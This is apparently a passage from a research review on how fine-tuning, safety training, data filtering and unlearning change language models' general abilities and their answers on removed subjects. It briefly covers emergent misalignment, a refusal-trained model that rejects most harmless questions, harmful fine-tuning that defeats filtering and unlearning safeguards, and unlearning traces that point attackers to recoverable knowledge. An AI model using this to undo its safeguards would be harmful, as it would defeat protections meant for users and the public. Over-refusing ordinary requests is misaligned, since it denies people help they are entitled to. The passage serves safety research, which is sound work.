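A model can also change internally in ways that few of its answers reveal. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a way to look for such changes without knowing what a model was trained on. The researchers ran 10,000 ordinary texts through a model before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions, they calculated

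δ = average of (activations after fine-tuning − activations before)

at a layer halfway through the network. The texts cover all sorts of subjects, so changes that depend on the subject mostly cancel out in the average. What remains is a constant push that the fine-tuned model applies whatever it is reading.

They interpreted δ in two ways. First, they inserted it into a simple prompt and looked at which tokens the model then gave a high probability. Second, they added a multiple of it to the activations while the model answered an unrelated request, which exaggerates its effect. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the likely tokens included "stocks" and "investments". When they asked this model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist while adding δ, it wrote about tripling the risk to make higher returns.

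They found readable traces across 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had been trained on false facts about baking, some had become misaligned after training on bad advice, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers. GPT-5 tried to work out what each model had been trained to do. Compared with when it could only chat with the models, GPT-5 with the traces was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

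The push is present even on text that has nothing to do with the training, which suggests that narrow training affects the rest of the model too. It also seems to do some harm. Removing it made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting their training data but better at predicting unrelated text.

The researchers suggest that the traces may come from how people build such models. If every training example is about baking, a constant push towards baking lowers the loss on all of them, and the data contains no text on other subjects where that push would raise the loss. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the traces, although it sometimes made the model learn the intended lesson less well. The researchers call the effect a form of overfitting and warn that narrowly trained research models may be poor stand-ins for models with broader training.

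That warning applies to some of the evidence on emergent misalignment, since six of the 33 models came from that research. It may apply less to unlearning, because the retain set usually supplies some of the missing variety. But this is a guess, since none of the 33 models had gone through unlearning.

A trace comparison is most useful for helping a developer choose which behaviour to test next. It doesn't measure damage by itself, because a large change in activations can be harmless, and Xu and colleagues showed that a small change near the output can ruin a model's answers.

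### What would justify the word "undamaged"

To call a model undamaged in its performance, representations and behaviour, a developer would need several measurements of the same model:

1. **A reference model.** The comparison should include one, or the best affordable substitute.
2. **General benchmarks with a stated margin.** The developer should decide beforehand how large a loss would matter and show that the whole 95% range is smaller, using either loss on text (as the compute ratio does) or accuracy.
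3. **Separate scores by distance from the target.** Neighbouring subjects need enough questions of their own, and the collateral damage ratio can relate their losses to the loss on the target.
4. **Written answers to harmless questions near the target.** The developer should fix the questions in advance and report how many answers are incoherent.
5. **A search for failures in both directions.** The altered model should not have many more failures than the reference model after equal effort.
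6. **A blind comparison of ordinary answers.** It should cover dispositions as well as knowledge, and use more than one judge.
7. **Activations on unrelated text.** If there is a constant difference, the developer should remove it and check whether predictions improve.
8. **A relearning test wherever a score has dropped.** This helps to tell a lost ability from a hidden one.

None of the studies described so far made all of these measurements on one model. A reference model is expensive, but some of the other measurements are cheap. Pope and colleagues spent about nine cents on each description they tested, and a few hundred fixed questions near the target would have exposed damage from all four methods Ko and colleagues examined.

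## Is lost general ability an unavoidable price of targeted training?

When tests find that a model has lost general ability, a developer needs to know whether a better method would have avoided the loss. Most of the evidence comes from training that adds something, such as programming skill or a habit of refusing harmful requests. Unlearning is a harder case because it is meant to remove something the model has already learned.

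Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989 under the name catastrophic interference.

### How learning one task can undo another

Suppose a model has two weights and computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from two inputs. In the old task, the inputs are (1, 0) and the correct output is 1. The weights (1, 0) give this output. In the new task, the inputs are (1, 1) and the correct output is 3.

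Let the loss be half the squared error. The model's output on the new task is 1, so the loss is 2 and the gradient is (−2, −2). With a learning rate of 0.25, one training step moves the weights to (1.5, 0.5). The loss on the new task falls to 0.5, but the output on the old task is now 1.5, so the loss on that task rises from 0 to 0.125. If training continues, the weights approach (2, 1), where the loss is 0 on the new task and 0.5 on the old one.

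For a small step, the old loss changes by about

−η(g_old · g_new)

where η is the learning rate and the dot product multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds the results. After the first step, g_old is (0.5, 0) and g_new is (−1, −1), so the product is −0.5 and the next step raises the old loss again.

This forgetting was avoidable, because the weights (1, 2) solve both tasks. Training on the new task alone didn't reach them, because they do no better on that task than (2, 1). If the new task had instead required an output of 2 for the inputs (1, 0), no weights could have solved both. Researchers disagree about which case is closer to what happens in a language model.

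### The alignment tax

Early evidence on chat models comes from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by contractors, trained a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and then used reinforcement learning to make the first model give such answers more often. People liked InstructGPT's answers much better than GPT-3's, but scores on several standard tests fell. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an alignment tax.

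The table shows the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, when the prompt included a few worked examples. Higher scores are better.

| Test | GPT-3 | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
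| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The last column shows the effect of rehearsal, which is training on old material alongside the new. At each step, Ouyang and colleagues also trained the model to predict some pretraining text. In the two-weight example, adding the old task's gradient pulls w₁ back towards 1, and training ends at (1, 2).

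Rehearsal recovered all of the loss on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of it on DROP and translation, with little effect on how people rated the answers. It doubled reinforcement learning time, but the whole stage still used less than 2% of the compute spent on pretraining GPT-3. Rehearsal worked less well without worked examples in the prompt, where the DROP score fell from 27.5 to 13.1 and recovered only to 15.2. Part of that drop may come from the style of the answers, because DROP grades each answer by its overlap with a short reference answer.

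### The safety tax

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger loss in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The researchers fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a version of Qwen that others had trained to reason, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses, using two datasets. Every response in DirectRefusal has a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal. The responses in SafeChain contain long reasoning written by a version of DeepSeek-R1.

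| Model | Competition maths (AIME24) | Graduate science (GPQA) | Maths (MATH500) | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8% |

Safety training with DirectRefusal left the model worse at reasoning than Qwen had been before its reasoning training. Huang and colleagues conclude that a trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training.

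Their other results make that conclusion less certain. Training on SafeChain lowered the GPQA score of a different reasoning model, made by DeepSeek, by only one point, while DirectRefusal lowered it by 15. They suspect that SafeChain did less harm because its text resembled what this model would have written. But the model also learned less from SafeChain, since its rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%.

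In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested that suspicion on the 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1. They had the model rewrite each safety example in its own words before training on it. If a rewrite ran too long or commented on the instructions, they kept the original. Fine-tuning on the original DirectRefusal examples cut the model's average score on four reasoning tests from 57.8% to 18.5%, while fine-tuning on the rewritten examples cut it only to 48.7%. The model trained on the rewritten examples answered 96.3% of harmful prompts safely, compared with 99.5% for the model trained on the originals.

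This is strong evidence that much of the loss in ability comes from the wording of the examples, because the questions and the lesson stayed the same. Rewriting helped less with a third dataset, STAR-1, where it raised the reasoning average by only 3.4 points. The 32-billion-parameter model gained 13 points from rewriting but still finished 8 points below where it had started.

Xie and colleagues also found that ten STAR-1 examples raised the share of safe answers from 38.3% to 98.2%. A model may therefore need far fewer than a thousand examples to learn to refuse. But the model trained on ten examples refused most of the harmless questions in a test of excessive caution, so it had not learned which requests to refuse.

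*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train DeepSeek reasoning models in two ways. The simpler method rewarded safe responses with a single score. The paper's own method rewarded four aspects of a safe response separately and mixed in practice on reasoning tasks. The table gives the average score on five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge.

| Parameters | Before | Single safety reward | SAVeR² |
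|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9 | 44.2 | 47.4 |
| 7 billion | 65.5 | 61.8 | 64.8 |
| 14 billion | 73.4 | 72.5 | 73.8 |

All of these losses are far smaller than those from DirectRefusal. At 14 billion parameters, the average safety score still rose from 65.8 to 82.1 with the single reward and to 94.3 with SAVeR². The method also worked on the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, although the model's MMLU score fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

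These results can't establish Sun and colleagues' claim that their method effectively eliminates the safety tax. The 7-billion-parameter model lost six points on one programming test. More importantly, the training on reasoning tasks could have raised the scores enough to hide a loss. To rule this out, they would have to compare SAVeR² with a model that had the same reasoning training but no safety training.

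### RL's Razor

Reinforcement learning may do less harm because a model learns from answers it already tends to give. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested this explanation with a measure called Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one prompt, the divergence between the original model π₀ and the trained model π is

KL(π₀‖π) = sum over all answers y of π₀(y) × log(π₀(y)/π(y))

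It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and large if the trained model has almost stopped giving answers that the original gave often.

Suppose a question has two correct answers and one wrong one, and the original model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. One trained model gives them 0.62, 0.37 and 0.01, and another gives them 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Both are right 99% of the time. But the divergence is 0.43 for the first and 1.28 for the second, because the second model has also nearly stopped giving one of the correct answers.

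Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task, they compared supervised fine-tuning on correct examples with reinforcement learning that rewarded only success. They trained dozens of models with different settings so they could compare the methods at equal success on the new task. They tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU and HumanEval.

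Scores on earlier abilities stayed almost the same when the model learned the new task through reinforcement learning, but fell substantially when it learned through supervised fine-tuning. The difference was greatest in mathematics, where even a small improvement from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp loss elsewhere.

Finding out what predicts forgetting required far more training runs than were practical with a language model, so the researchers used a small network that had learned to classify both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even digit as a correct answer for an even image, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each measure explained.

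| Measure of change | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original, on the new task | 96% |
| The same, with the two models swapped in the formula | 93% |
| Change in activations | 52–55% |
| Change in weights | 34–58% |

In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their measurements.

A correlation like this could arise simply because longer training increases both divergence and forgetting. To address this, the researchers calculated labels for the digit task that were always correct and as close as possible to the original network's own answers. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. They also fine-tuned a model on answers from one that had gone through reinforcement learning, and it retained as much as that model had. The harm therefore depends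 on which correct answers the developer chooses, not on the use of supervised training itself.

Penalising wrong answers does not seem to explain why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model only on its own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, it retained about as much as with ordinary reinforcement learning. A method that penalised wrong answers but used examples from other models caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning.

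The paper also proves, for a simplified case, that reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward settles on the successful solution closest to the original model. Real neural networks don't meet all the conditions of the proof. The proof also measures closeness with the swapped version of the formula, which was the slightly weaker predictor of lost general ability.

Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown why divergence on the new task predicts losses elsewhere. The two-weight example shows that this relationship can't hold in every case. The weights (2, 1) and (1, 2) give the same output on the new task, so no measurement on that task could distinguish them, yet only one solves the old task. In real networks, a large divergence may indicate that training has disturbed much of what the tasks share.

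### Other ways to limit the loss

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the method behind the adapters compared with GRAM, limits training to the product of two thin matrices, which it adds to a frozen weight matrix W:

W_new = W + γAB

If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the rank is 16, A has 16 columns and B has 16 rows, so training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The factor γ is a fixed scale.

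*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with ordinary fine-tuning by training Llama 2 on 20 billion tokens of Python code. The model scored 26.3% on HumanEval after ordinary fine-tuning and 22.4% after LoRA, even with a high rank of 256. On three tests of common sense and science, it scored 54.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and 61.7% after LoRA.

Part of this advantage comes from learning less, but probably not all of it. When Biderman and colleagues trained on programming questions and answers instead, high-rank LoRA matched ordinary fine-tuning on HumanEval and still forgot less. After training on mathematical web pages, however, ordinary fine-tuning scored 29.3% on school mathematics problems, against 20.3% for LoRA, and forgot hardly any more. These pages consist largely of ordinary English sentences, so they may have served as a kind of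 rehearsal.

LoRA's advantage also depends on its settings. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA generally causes less forgetting, even when both methods fit the new task equally well, but can cause more at high learning rates. In one experiment in *Least but not Last* (2026), ordinary LoRA had a forgetting score of 6.6, slightly worse than the 5.3 for full fine-tuning. Adapters that trained other components of the weight matrices scored about 2.1 without losing accuracy on the new task.

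Xie and colleagues trained an adapter on their rewritten safety examples. The resulting model gave safe answers to 98.7% of harmful prompts, and its reasoning average rose slightly, from 57.8% to 59.2%. If this result holds up, a model can learn to refuse without a measurable loss in reasoning. But an adapter trained on the original examples changed none of the three refusal scores, so it had probably learned almost nothing. The experiment is worth repeating with settings under which both adapters learn.

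A drift penalty is a term added to the loss that grows as the model moves away from the original. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) adds such a penalty to LoRA, mainly to protect the weights that matter for earlier tasks. It reduced forgetting by roughly four percentage points, but stronger penalties made the model learn less or learn more slowly.

Ouyang and colleagues tried penalising KL divergence on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Even at 100 times the usual strength, the penalty didn't fully restore the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP, and the model earned much less reward. This suggests that staying close to the original model on the new task isn't always enough, though the test is imperfect because earlier fine-tuning had already changed the model. Rehearsal worked better, probably because it trains directly on text that exercises the old abilities.

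Sun and colleagues use a more selective method. When the safety gradient g_s conflicts with the reasoning gradient g_r, they remove the conflicting part:

g_new = g_s − (g_s · g_r / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

After the first step of the two-weight example, this turns the new task's gradient from (−1, −1) into (0, −1). Only w₂ changes, and the loss on the old task stays the same. Without this adjustment to the gradient, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.6% instead of 93.1% on 500 mathematics problems. That gap is about 1.4 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

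A developer can instead repair the model after training by taking a weighted average of the original weights and the trained ones. Halfway between (1, 0) and (2, 1) is (1.5, 0.5), where the old loss is 0.125 instead of 0.5 and the new loss is 0.5 instead of the original 2. The average removes three quarters of the damage and keeps three quarters of the improvement, because halving an error quarters its square. Large networks aren't this simple, but averaging can work there too. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study by Lin and colleagues that compared several remedies for the alignment tax. Averaging did best, though a slight loss remained.

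### Unnecessary change or competition for parameters

One explanation for the loss of general ability is that training changes a model more than the task requires. The other is that old and new abilities depend on the same parameters, so learning the new ones necessarily weakens the old ones.

The first explanation fits the largest losses better. Rewriting the DirectRefusal examples reduced the loss in reasoning from 39 points to 9, and the model still learned to refuse almost as reliably. If refusing had needed the capacity that the model used for reasoning, rewording the examples should not have helped so much. Shenfeld and colleagues also fine-tuned models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and found a similar trade-off in all of them, although a larger model should have more capacity for both abilities. Earlier studies that they cite found less forgetting in larger models, so this point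 is less settled.

Competition may still account for some of the smaller losses that remain. Rehearsal did not fully restore translation or DROP, and no remedy has reliably removed every loss on a demanding task. Competition and unnecessary change are compatible explanations, since an unnecessary change can harm an old ability only if it alters parameters that ability uses. Where a drop in performance is quickly reversed, the model may in some cases have kept the ability.

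An experiment could distinguish between the explanations by varying model size and training answers independently. Researchers would pretrain models of several sizes on the same text, then teach each one the same new skill to the same level. Some models would learn from answers similar to their own, and others from equally correct but less similar answers. If unnecessary change causes forgetting, the amount forgotten should depend on the divergence and little on model size. If competition is the cause, smaller models should forget more at the same divergence.

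The researchers would also train models of each size on the new task and plenty of old material together, until scores on both the new and old tasks stopped improving. A control model of each size would train on the same old material alone. If the two did equally well on the old tasks, a model of that size could hold both abilities, and any forgetting under ordinary training would be a fault of the method. If only the larger models matched their controls, the smaller ones would lack the capacity for both. Ouyang and colleagues' rehearsal run comes close to this design but had no such control, so the three-point drop that remained in translation could be due to either the training method or limited capacity.

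## How does a model behave where the capability is missing?

Even if a method spares everything outside its target, users will sooner or later ask the model about the subject it lacks. Suppose someone asks a model without medical knowledge how to treat a blood clot in an artery. It could respond in at least five ways:

- It could admit that it doesn't know.
- It could refuse, because its developer trained it to decline medical questions.
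- It could invent a treatment and describe it in fluent sentences.
- It could produce broken text, such as one phrase repeated over and over.
- It could find the answer in a medical article that the user has pasted into the prompt.

Admitting ignorance and reading the article are signs of a coherent model, since both fit the model's knowledge and abilities. Refusing is also a sign of coherence if the model still answers questions on other subjects. Made-up answers are harder to classify, because ordinary models also make things up about subjects where their knowledge is poor. Broken text is the clearest sign of damage, since a model that only lacks facts should still be able to write sentences.

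### What filtered models write about medicine

Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to chat, then examined their free-form answers to questions from HealthSearchQA, a collection of health questions that people often type into search engines. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each response was in fluent English, whether it was an attempt at a relevant answer, and whether its statements were correct.

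In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the token-filtered models were about four times less coherent and relevant than the unfiltered model, and ten times less correct. A figure caption in their paper gives different numbers, a factor of three for coherence and relevance and up to 20 for correctness. Filtering out whole documents had a milder effect. On the non-medical instructions in Alpaca, a general instruction set, filtering lowered the scores very slightly, but they ran this comparison only once.

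The drop in coherence is more surprising than the drop in correctness, because an answer only had to read like normal English to pass, even if it was illogical. Since the unfiltered model's pass rate can't exceed 100%, a threefold drop means that at most a third of the token-filtered models' answers passed. These models lacked medical facts, and they also often failed to write normal English about medicine.

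The table summarises how each model answered the question of how adults usually get botulism, a form of food poisoning.

| Training data | Answer |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Food contaminated with a bacterium that produces a toxin |
| Medical documents removed | Food poisoning, with salmonella and mould toxins among the causes |
| Medical tokens masked from the loss | Bullying, peer pressure and social media |
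| Medical tokens replaced with placeholders | A new or larger cell forms through "cell division", a phrase the answer keeps repeating |

When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three filtered models gave answers about low temperatures. Their training data presumably included plenty of text about cold weather, so their answers used that sense of the word.

### Damage, or ignorance without the habit of admitting it

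A model trained on filtered data is roughly its own reference model, so its false medical answers are a consequence of the missing text rather than collateral damage. The cause of the broken sentences is less clear. Replacing tokens with placeholders leaves gaps mid-sentence, and many of the words in a medical question hardly ever appear in the resulting model's training data. A model trained on complete documents that never mentioned medicine might write about it more smoothly. The document-filtered model did, but its training data also contained more medical text, so the experiment can't show whether the complete documents or the additional medical text made the difference.

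A simpler explanation is that the models probably never learned to admit ignorance, and filtering created many more occasions when they should. Rathi and Radford print each model's answers to five questions. None of the fifteen answers from filtered models admits to not knowing, but neither does any of the five from the unfiltered model. The researchers trained all the models to answer questions, and they describe no training in admitting ignorance. If this explanation is right, a developer should be able to teach a filtered model to say when it doesn't know.

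### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

Rathi and Radford tried something close to this by fine-tuning the chat models to refuse health questions in one sentence and answer Alpaca instructions normally. They repeated the training with three random seeds and tested the models on new examples of both kinds of prompt.

The model trained with placeholders refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable rise in refusals on Alpaca. The model trained with masked tokens refused slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model did badly, refusing general instructions almost as often as health questions. Only the placeholder filter, then, made refusal training work better. When the researchers trained the models to produce a special refusal token instead of a sentence, placeholders again worked best, but the document-filtered model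 was only slightly worse.

Their explanation is that the model learns to separate words it has trained on from words it hasn't. Medical questions look unfamiliar, and refusal training teaches the model to refuse questions that look that way. Document filtering may do worse because it leaves scattered medical passages in the training data. These make the words familiar to the model without teaching it enough to recognise the subject as medicine.

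If this explanation is right, a developer would also struggle to train a filtered model to discuss one branch of medicine and refuse another, since probes on these models had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. The model might also refuse harmless questions about any subject it had rarely read about, such as an obscure board game. Alpaca doesn't test this, because its instructions mostly concern familiar subjects.

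### Why toxicity may be different from knowledge

By contrast, Rathi and Radford report that Longpre and colleagues (2024) and Li and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on less toxic text were worse at recognising toxicity and harder to train to refuse toxic requests. Li and colleagues suggested that a model sometimes has to understand harmful behaviour to resist it, as did Maini and colleagues (2025) in a similar study that O'Brien and colleagues cite.

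O'Brien and colleagues tested Maini and colleagues' models and found that filtering out toxic text did not consistently make the models more resistant to harmful fine-tuning. A prompt containing several examples of bad behaviour could still make them behave the same way.

Rathi and Radford think the difference comes from the words. A medical question contains terms that a filtered model has rarely or never seen, while an insult usually combines ordinary words in a hostile way. Removing toxic documents leaves those words in the training data, so the model can't recognize an insult by unfamiliar vocabulary. It has to judge what the words mean together, with fewer examples to learn from.

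O'Brien and colleagues instead offer a speculative explanation based on the precision of scientific facts, as part of their case for filtering knowledge. A model can be abusive without any precise information, but it can't describe a particular mutation in a virus unless it has learned about that mutation or can work it out. The two explanations are compatible. The most direct test would be to filter toxicity and scientific knowledge from the same training data and compare the results, but neither team did this.

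Some targets, such as manipulating people, don't fit clearly into either category. Manipulation is partly a skill, but it uses everyday language and draws on many kinds of text. Under both explanations, filtering should work less well for manipulation than for virology.

### When the prompt supplies the missing fact

A model may lack a fact but still be able to use it when someone provides it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers from the WMDP forget set. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the questions to meet three conditions:

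1. An expert would know the one correct answer without seeing the abstract.
2. A non-expert would find the question hard without the abstract.
3. A non-expert would find it trivial with the abstract.

In the closed-book version, the models saw only the question and the possible answers, while the open-book version also included the abstract. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered model did well on the open-book version. The filtered models had never trained on most documents of this kind, but they could find a statement about virology in a passage and match it to an answer.

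This result is some of the best evidence that a filtered model is coherent where the capability is missing. Finding an answer in a passage is a general skill that a model can learn from text on any subject, and filtering left it intact even for the removed subject. The result also makes it unlikely that unfamiliar terms alone cause the broken writing in the medical experiment, although that experiment used smaller models and a different kind of filter. An open-book test of the models trained with placeholders would help settle this, but nobody has reported one.

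The test questions were deliberately trivial for anyone with the abstract, so a good score requires little more than careful reading. It doesn't show that the models can do virology when they have the right documents. Comparing several papers, noticing a mistake in one or planning an experiment would require skills that the filtered text may have helped to teach.

Models trained with circuit breaking, which scrambles activations on harmful text, often failed to answer questions even when they were given an abstract containing the answer. A developer worried about weapons may welcome this, but it counts as damage relative to the reference model, because a model that had never read about the subject could still have found the answer in the abstract. The protection also failed in all the models when harmful fine-tuning was combined with open-book questions.

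### Broken text after unlearning

In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025) compare answers from the 34-billion-parameter Yi model before and after unlearning with RMU. The original model answered a question about plague in complete sentences. The unlearned model produced fragments of the question and then the word "Answer" several times. It still gave a clear, correct answer to a question about methods for sorting data into clusters.

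The same pattern appeared when the researchers used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of answers to 3,000 questions of each kind. The perplexities of the two models' answers differed clearly on hazardous subjects but were indistinguishable on general questions. The average general question therefore didn't trigger the breakdown, although the search for knowledge holes had found many harmless questions that did.

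### The aim of fluent ignorance

In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) proposed that unlearning should produce a model that lacks the target knowledge, keeps its other abilities, resists attacks and still writes fluently when asked about the target. They called the last requirement seamlessness.

Their method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), trains a model to write more like a novice. It compares the model's own predictions after two introductions, one presenting the author as an expert in the subject and the other as a novice. For each possible next token x, the new target probability is

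P_new(x) ∝ P(x) × (P(x | novice) / P(x | expert))^η

where P(x) is the original probability, η sets the strength of the change, and ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose η is 1 and the original model gives a technical term a probability of 0.4 and a vague word 0.2. If the term is three times as likely after the expert introduction, and the vague word three times as likely after the novice one, their values become 0.13 and 0.6 before rescaling. The model now prefers the vague word by more than four to one.

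This alone made smaller models produce gibberish, so Gandikota and colleagues added training on fluent continuations. They generated these continuations after a stock sentence that called the subject harmful and suggested something more fun, which explains some of the strange answers. A question about a virus linked to cancer led to a digression on computer viruses and video games, and a question about viral genetics led to a list of inspirational quotations. In another answer, the model guessed "Maybe alphaviruses are alpha dominant" and then called the subject too dangerous to pursue.

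These answers are closer to English than RMU's fragments, but an honest novice wouldn't write them. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that the text sometimes lacks "semantic coherence". They had trained the model to avoid the subject, not to recognise that it doesn't know the answer.

A separate Llama model measured fluency by calculating the perplexity of each answer. Lower values are meant to indicate more fluent text. The table gives results for the original model, RMU and ELM, in that order, with accuracy in per cent on the WMDP biology questions.

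| Model | Biology accuracy | Perplexity of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 64.4 / 30.5 / 29.7 | 6.0 / 24.8 / 10.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.2 / 49.4 / 33.3 | 9.1 / 4.1 / 4.5 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 71.3 / 46.2 / 32.2 | 3.6 / 3.0 / 7.4 |

On Zephyr, ELM and RMU removed about the same amount of knowledge, but ELM's answers were much more fluent. RMU scored better on fluency on both Llama models, but it also left much more of the knowledge in place, so its answers were less likely to become incoherent.

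Perplexity is a poor measure of fluency because repetitive text is easy to predict. One altered version of ELM answered a question with little more than the word "crefactor" and a series of numbers. Its answers had an average perplexity of 9.5, better than the 11.0 for the full method in the same comparison. A judge that reads the answers would notice the incoherent text.

Whether researchers find broken text also depends on which questions they ask the model. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) measures coherence with AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. A model could pass that test and still write nonsense about the erased concept. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) uses questions closer to the erased concept, which are harmless but share a word with it. If the concept were Harry Potter, for example, the questions might be about Prince Harry or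 Harry Houdini. A judge checks whether the answer still means the same as the original model's. Neither test covers questions about the concept itself, where a developer would also want to know whether the model admits ignorance.

### Recognising an unlearned model from its answers

If an unlearned model were the same as one that had never learned the material, its answers on unrelated subjects should show little trace of the unlearning. Chen and colleagues tested whether a classifier could tell an unlearned model from the original. They applied two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, separately to each of four chat models. They trained the classifier on answers to both hazardous and general questions, then tested it on new ones. Guessing would be right half the time.

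With RMU, the classifier identified the source of an answer about a hazardous subject at least 91% of the time. On general questions from MMLU, its accuracy was 54% for the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr, 77% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, 79% for Llama and 96% for Yi. With NPO, accuracy was 99% to 100% even for Zephyr, because NPO had also made answers on unrelated subjects worse. A classifier given the models' final activations instead of their text was nearly perfect for both methods.

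The NPO result is good evidence of damage, since the answers themselves had deteriorated. The RMU result is harder to interpret because Yi's answers to general questions had normal perplexity, so the classifier was picking up differences that need not make an answer worse. Almost any further training might leave a recognisable style. The main experiments compare each unlearned model only with its original. A better control would be a model fine-tuned for the same number of steps on harmless text. If the classifier recognised that model just as easily, the traces would come from fine-tuning in general rather than from unlearning.

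Traces of unlearning also create a practical risk, because someone who finds them knows that the missing knowledge may still be in the model and can concentrate on trying to recover it.

### Whether a model knows what it lacks

None of these studies reports a direct test of whether a model can tell which knowledge it is missing. The refusal experiment comes closest, but it trained models to decline all questions on a subject, whether or not they knew the answers.

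Chen and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. After NPO, models tend to put most of their probability on a single next token, which makes them easy to detect. If a model's output reflected its lack of knowledge, we would expect the probability to be spread more widely. But a high probability on one token doesn't measure confidence in an answer, because the model may only be predicting that the last token will repeat.

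A direct test would start with calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. A filtered model that answered 28 of 100 medical questions correctly with an average confidence of 70% would be overconfident by 42 points. On a four-option test, a well-calibrated model that knew nothing would give each option about 25%. Many of the filtering and unlearning studies report accuracy near chance, but that result is consistent with both this model and one that puts 90% on a wrong answer. Researchers could easily check calibration wherever they have kept the probabilities.

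The second part of the test would measure how often a model abstains from answering and whether it abstains on the right questions. Researchers would teach the original, filtered and unlearned models to say "I don't know", using the same examples from outside the target subject. They would then ask each model about the target subject, giving one point for a right answer, none for abstaining and minus one for a wrong answer. Under this scoring, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and guessing at random among four options would lose half a point per question on average.

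The questions should include some medical ones that the filtered model can still answer and some on harmless subjects it can answer little about. A model that tracks its own knowledge will answer the questions it can and decline the others, rather than declining every question it recognises as medical. The researchers could also repeat each question with a passage that contains the answer, which should raise the model's confidence and stop it abstaining. If the filtered model passed these tests and the unlearned one did not, that would be strong evidence that unlearning had damaged more than the model's store of facts.

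## Does general ability bring an omitted capability back?

A model that lacks a capability when training ends may not lack it for long. A good chemist who has never read about a particular poison might work out how to make it from ordinary chemistry. If a language model can do the same, leaving a capability out of training leaves the model intact but doesn't create a lasting gap. The risk should be greatest in the most capable models, since they have the most general ability to draw on. Most experiments on filtering use small models, so it matters how the gap changes as models grow.

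### The gap in larger models

So far, filtering has opened a wider gap in larger models. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, some on ordinary text and others on text without medicine, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They express the gap as a compute slowdown, the inverse of the compute ratio, calculated from fully trained models of different sizes. On logarithmic scales, the ordinary models' medical loss L and training compute C lie close to a line, L = aC^−α, where a and α are constants. If a filtered model trained with compute C_f has the loss this line gives for compute C_b, the slowdown is C_f/C_b.

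At 1.8 billion parameters, replacing medical tokens with placeholders caused a slowdown of more than 7,000 times, while discarding whole documents caused one of about 30 times. Both kinds of filtering had less effect in smaller models.

These slowdowns seem more dramatic than the differences in loss that produce them. If α is 0.05, a filtered model whose medical loss is 56% higher than an ordinary model's has a slowdown of about 7,000, and one whose loss is 19% higher has a slowdown of about 30.

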